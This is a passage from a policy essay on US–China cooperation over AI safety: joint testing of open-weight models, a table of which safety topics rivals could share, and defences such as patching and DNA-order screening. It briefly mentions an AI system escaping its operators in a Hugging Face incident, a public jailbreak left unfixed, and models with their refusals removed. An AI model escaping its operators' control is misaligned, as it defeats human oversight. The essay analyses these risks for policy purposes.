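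The programme announced in Shanghai was mainly about access to AI. Yao Xu of Fudan University described WAICO as a response to needs in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and said members also wanted help managing risks and creating safeguards. That need would give allied governments a reason to take part. Many countries that use Chinese models have no testing institute, and their hospitals and ministries need to know how to run these models safely. Yao said Western countries were welcome to join.

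The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it formed with 23 countries and the EU to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft warned that they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's. The department had not finalised or sent the letter. If it sent the letter, countries that want both American chips and Chinese models would have to choose, and allied safety standards would probably reach fewer of the places where people use outside developers' models.

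### Joint rules for open-weight models

Loke and Casper think that open-weight models are the best place for the United States and China to start. Most AI agreements are hard to check because a company can hide what a closed model does. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's inspectors. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a disaster caused by an open model would damage the industry in both countries.

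They propose a working group of technical and policy experts, which could later write standards for high-risk models. The United States and China have already done some of this work. CAISI, a US government center, tests Chinese open models. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more carefully, and a Chinese think tank with government links has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

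Under the proposal, outsiders can inspect the weights only after the developer has published them. Inspection would show that the developer had broken the rule, and the developer's government could then prevent another violation, but the dangerous model could not be taken back. Preventing the first release would require testing the model beforehand, so the two countries would have to trust each other's testers or let a third party see the model.

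Inspection after release would still discourage cheating. A developer that claimed to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model would expect CAISI to check within days, and a Chinese institute could check an American developer's claims in the same way. For now, China and the United States could each run the same published tests on their own developers' models before release and let the other repeat them afterwards. The tests would have to measure what a model can do after somebody has removed its refusals.

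A joint rule would also need a good threshold for deciding which models it covers. The GCSP article finds governments converging on about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training calculations, combined with evidence of exceptional capability. But a rule based on the number of training calculations would miss the DeepSeek models that hackers favour. A rule based on tested hacking and biological abilities would be harder to write, but it would cover the models with dangerous capabilities.

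Joint open-weight rules also do not cover closed models, so companies could respond by keeping their strongest models private, as Alibaba has done. This would reduce misuse by outsiders but would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Helping a careless developer improve its safety makes sense when safety is a weakest-link good, and the United States has given an adversary this kind of help before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. American officials could explain these designs without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war.

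Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give this example and ask which AI safety work would be similarly safe to share (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). For each topic, they consider four dangers. Cooperation could make the most advanced models more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

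They conclude that it is easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They use "verification" to mean checking a claim that somebody has already made. Verification, such as confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, reveals less than an evaluation, such as finding out what data the company used.

But some topics within each area are safer than others. The table sorts the main ones according to the reasons Bucknall and colleagues give.

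| Topic | Risk of sharing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an AI incident and when to report it | Low | It writes down what both sides already know |
| General contents of a company's safety framework | Low | It needs no access to models |
| Confirming how much computing a training run used | Low to moderate | It does not improve models, but inspectors may learn about a data centre's security |
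| General standards for protecting weights | Low to moderate | Safe if companies keep their own defences secret |
| Software for running and recording tests | Low to moderate | The software need not contain dangerous questions |
| Checks built into chips | Moderate to high | Designing them may require details of the hardware |
| A shared computing cluster for safety research | High | Either side could use it for other work or tamper with it |
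| Tests of hacking or weapons abilities | High | They can contain secrets and give developers a target to aim for |
| Ways to get a model's best performance in a test | High | Developers can use the same methods to improve their products |

Methods for testing models can also be used to improve them. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and companies later built that instruction into some of their models. How risky Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices is therefore depends on what is shared. Agreeing when to test a model and who should see the results gives away little, but explaining how CAISI gets a model to attack Chrome could make the next Chinese model better at such attacks.

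Researchers have been cooperating for years without their governments' involvement. Bucknall and colleagues counted joint papers and found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-author.

Even safe help fails if the developer does not use it. Lack of technical knowledge was probably not why DeepSeek left a public jailbreak unfixed. A Chinese company has less reason to stop a foreign stranger from misusing its model than the Soviet Union had to keep control of its weapons, at least until a disaster damages the company's reputation or its government intervenes. Help will work best with companies that already want to improve. Tencent and Moonshot, which limited their models' hacking abilities in the autumn, would probably benefit from a reliable way to measure whether the limits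 worked.

### Defences that work against any model

Defence does not require an outside developer to cooperate, and it also works against misuse of American models. In cybersecurity, finding a fix is the best-shot part. Governments can do more than AI developers to get everybody to install it, which is the weaker-link part.

Early access to new models is the measure that depends most on allied companies. It helps software companies most when they can automatically send fixes to millions of users. Smaller hospitals and utilities may need money and staff more than early access.

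Governments can also require organisations to fix known security flaws. In 2021 America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix them. Governments could extend this approach to operators of power and water systems. CNAS wants CISA to issue alerts about particular Chinese models and to set up a centre through which companies can share information on AI threats. Basic precautions, such as changing old login keys, would also help.

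Biological defence can interrupt an attack at several points. Suppose that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting enough help from a model, a 30 percent chance of then obtaining the materials and making the agent, and a 50 percent chance of causing a large outbreak before health authorities contain it. The chance of success is:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 percent

If better checks on orders of synthetic DNA halve the middle figure, the chance of a successful attack falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. If a careless open release raised the chance of getting help to 80 percent, the attack would succeed 12 percent of the time without the checks and 6 percent with them. The checks remove four times as much risk in the second case, so they become more valuable as outside models become more dangerous.

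An attacker can look for a DNA seller that doesn't screen orders, but governments have more control over DNA, a physical product, than over a file. They can require laboratories to buy only from companies that screen orders, and they can block imports from those that don't. They can also monitor sewage for new viruses, stockpile protective masks and prepare factories to make vaccines. These measures would help against natural epidemics too, which makes the spending easier to justify.

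Defence can be worth more than its modest effect suggests because it works against every source of misuse. In the earlier example, allied rules left a risk of 2.3 points a year, of which 1.5 came from outside developers. A defence that stopped 30 percent of all catastrophes would remove about 0.7 points. Inclusion or restriction would have to cut the outside developers' risk by 46 percent to achieve the same reduction.

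Defence is less effective against some dangers. Better network security would help contain an AI system that had escaped its operators, as it would have helped Hugging Face, but patching does little against a system that finds new flaws faster than people can fix them. Defence also costs taxpayers and businesses money every year, while most of its benefit is invisible, so it is likely to fail through neglect.

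### The case for allied-only venues

Supporters of allied-only meetings can accept that China must eventually take part and still want to meet without it, because small groups are faster. Britain and the United States published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, while the ten members of the international testing network took 20 months to finish their first best-practice document. Adding a rival would probably slow the network further, especially if members had to negotiate each sentence.

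Trust matters most when testers share details, because a report on how a model broke into a network can help attackers do the same. Allies with intelligence agreements already have procedures for handling such information and people who may lawfully see it. But since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software and network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. An allied tester who warned a Chinese company about a serious flaw would have to assume that the Chinese government would soon know about it.

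A common position could also help in negotiations. If Britain, Japan and the EU have already agreed with Washington on a test, Beijing cannot offer each of them a separate, weaker arrangement. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development puts agreement among allies first.

These are good reasons to keep dangerous test results secret, but weaker reasons to write every standard in private. For example, a definition of an AI incident contains no secrets, and China is more likely to adopt one that it helped write. An allied position also provides little leverage unless the allies plan to negotiate. American officials have not said what limits on Chinese developers they would accept in return for relaxing chip controls, so Chinese officials have little reason to see an allied club as the first stage of an agreement. They can more easily describe it as containment, as the Global Times did with Amodei's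 proposal.

The aviation and nuclear industries have long combined public rules with confidential details. Allied governments could do the same by publishing what a test should measure while keeping the most dangerous questions and results among themselves. Z.ai's record on the Seoul commitments suggests that Chinese companies will agree to some common rules, but that those rules would need a way to check compliance.

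### Can governments pursue all four?

Talks can continue alongside restrictions. In November 2026, the United States announced its rule on overseas data centres three days before Trump met Xi, and the meeting still went ahead with promises of further cooperation on AI. But those promises required little of either side. Agreeing to a rule that required it to hold back a model would be a bigger concession for Beijing, which might want relief from the chip controls in return.

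The controls would help such a negotiation if Washington were ever willing to trade them away, because China would then have a reason to bargain. If Washington wants to keep them permanently, they mainly give China a reason to build its own chips. If China succeeded, the controls would be weaker, and a future agreement could also be harder to check because inspectors would know less about the hardware.

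Restricting a developer conflicts with helping it when the help makes its models more capable as well as safer. A government can consistently withhold advanced chips while sharing incident definitions, but it would undermine the restriction if it also worked with the developer on ways to get the best performance out of a model. Governments can avoid most of this conflict by limiting help to the low-risk topics in the table.

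The draft State Department letter would create a sharper conflict, because it would penalize countries for joining a body where they could discuss safety with China. Washington could keep its supply-chain coalition exclusive without applying that condition to safety talks.

Defence conflicts least with the other options. A browser fix protects users in Shanghai as well as in Chicago, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to want protection from epidemics. Defence competes with the other options mainly for money and attention. A government that expects chip controls or a summit to solve the problem may put off buying new equipment for its water system, even though the equipment would be useful regardless of whether they succeed.
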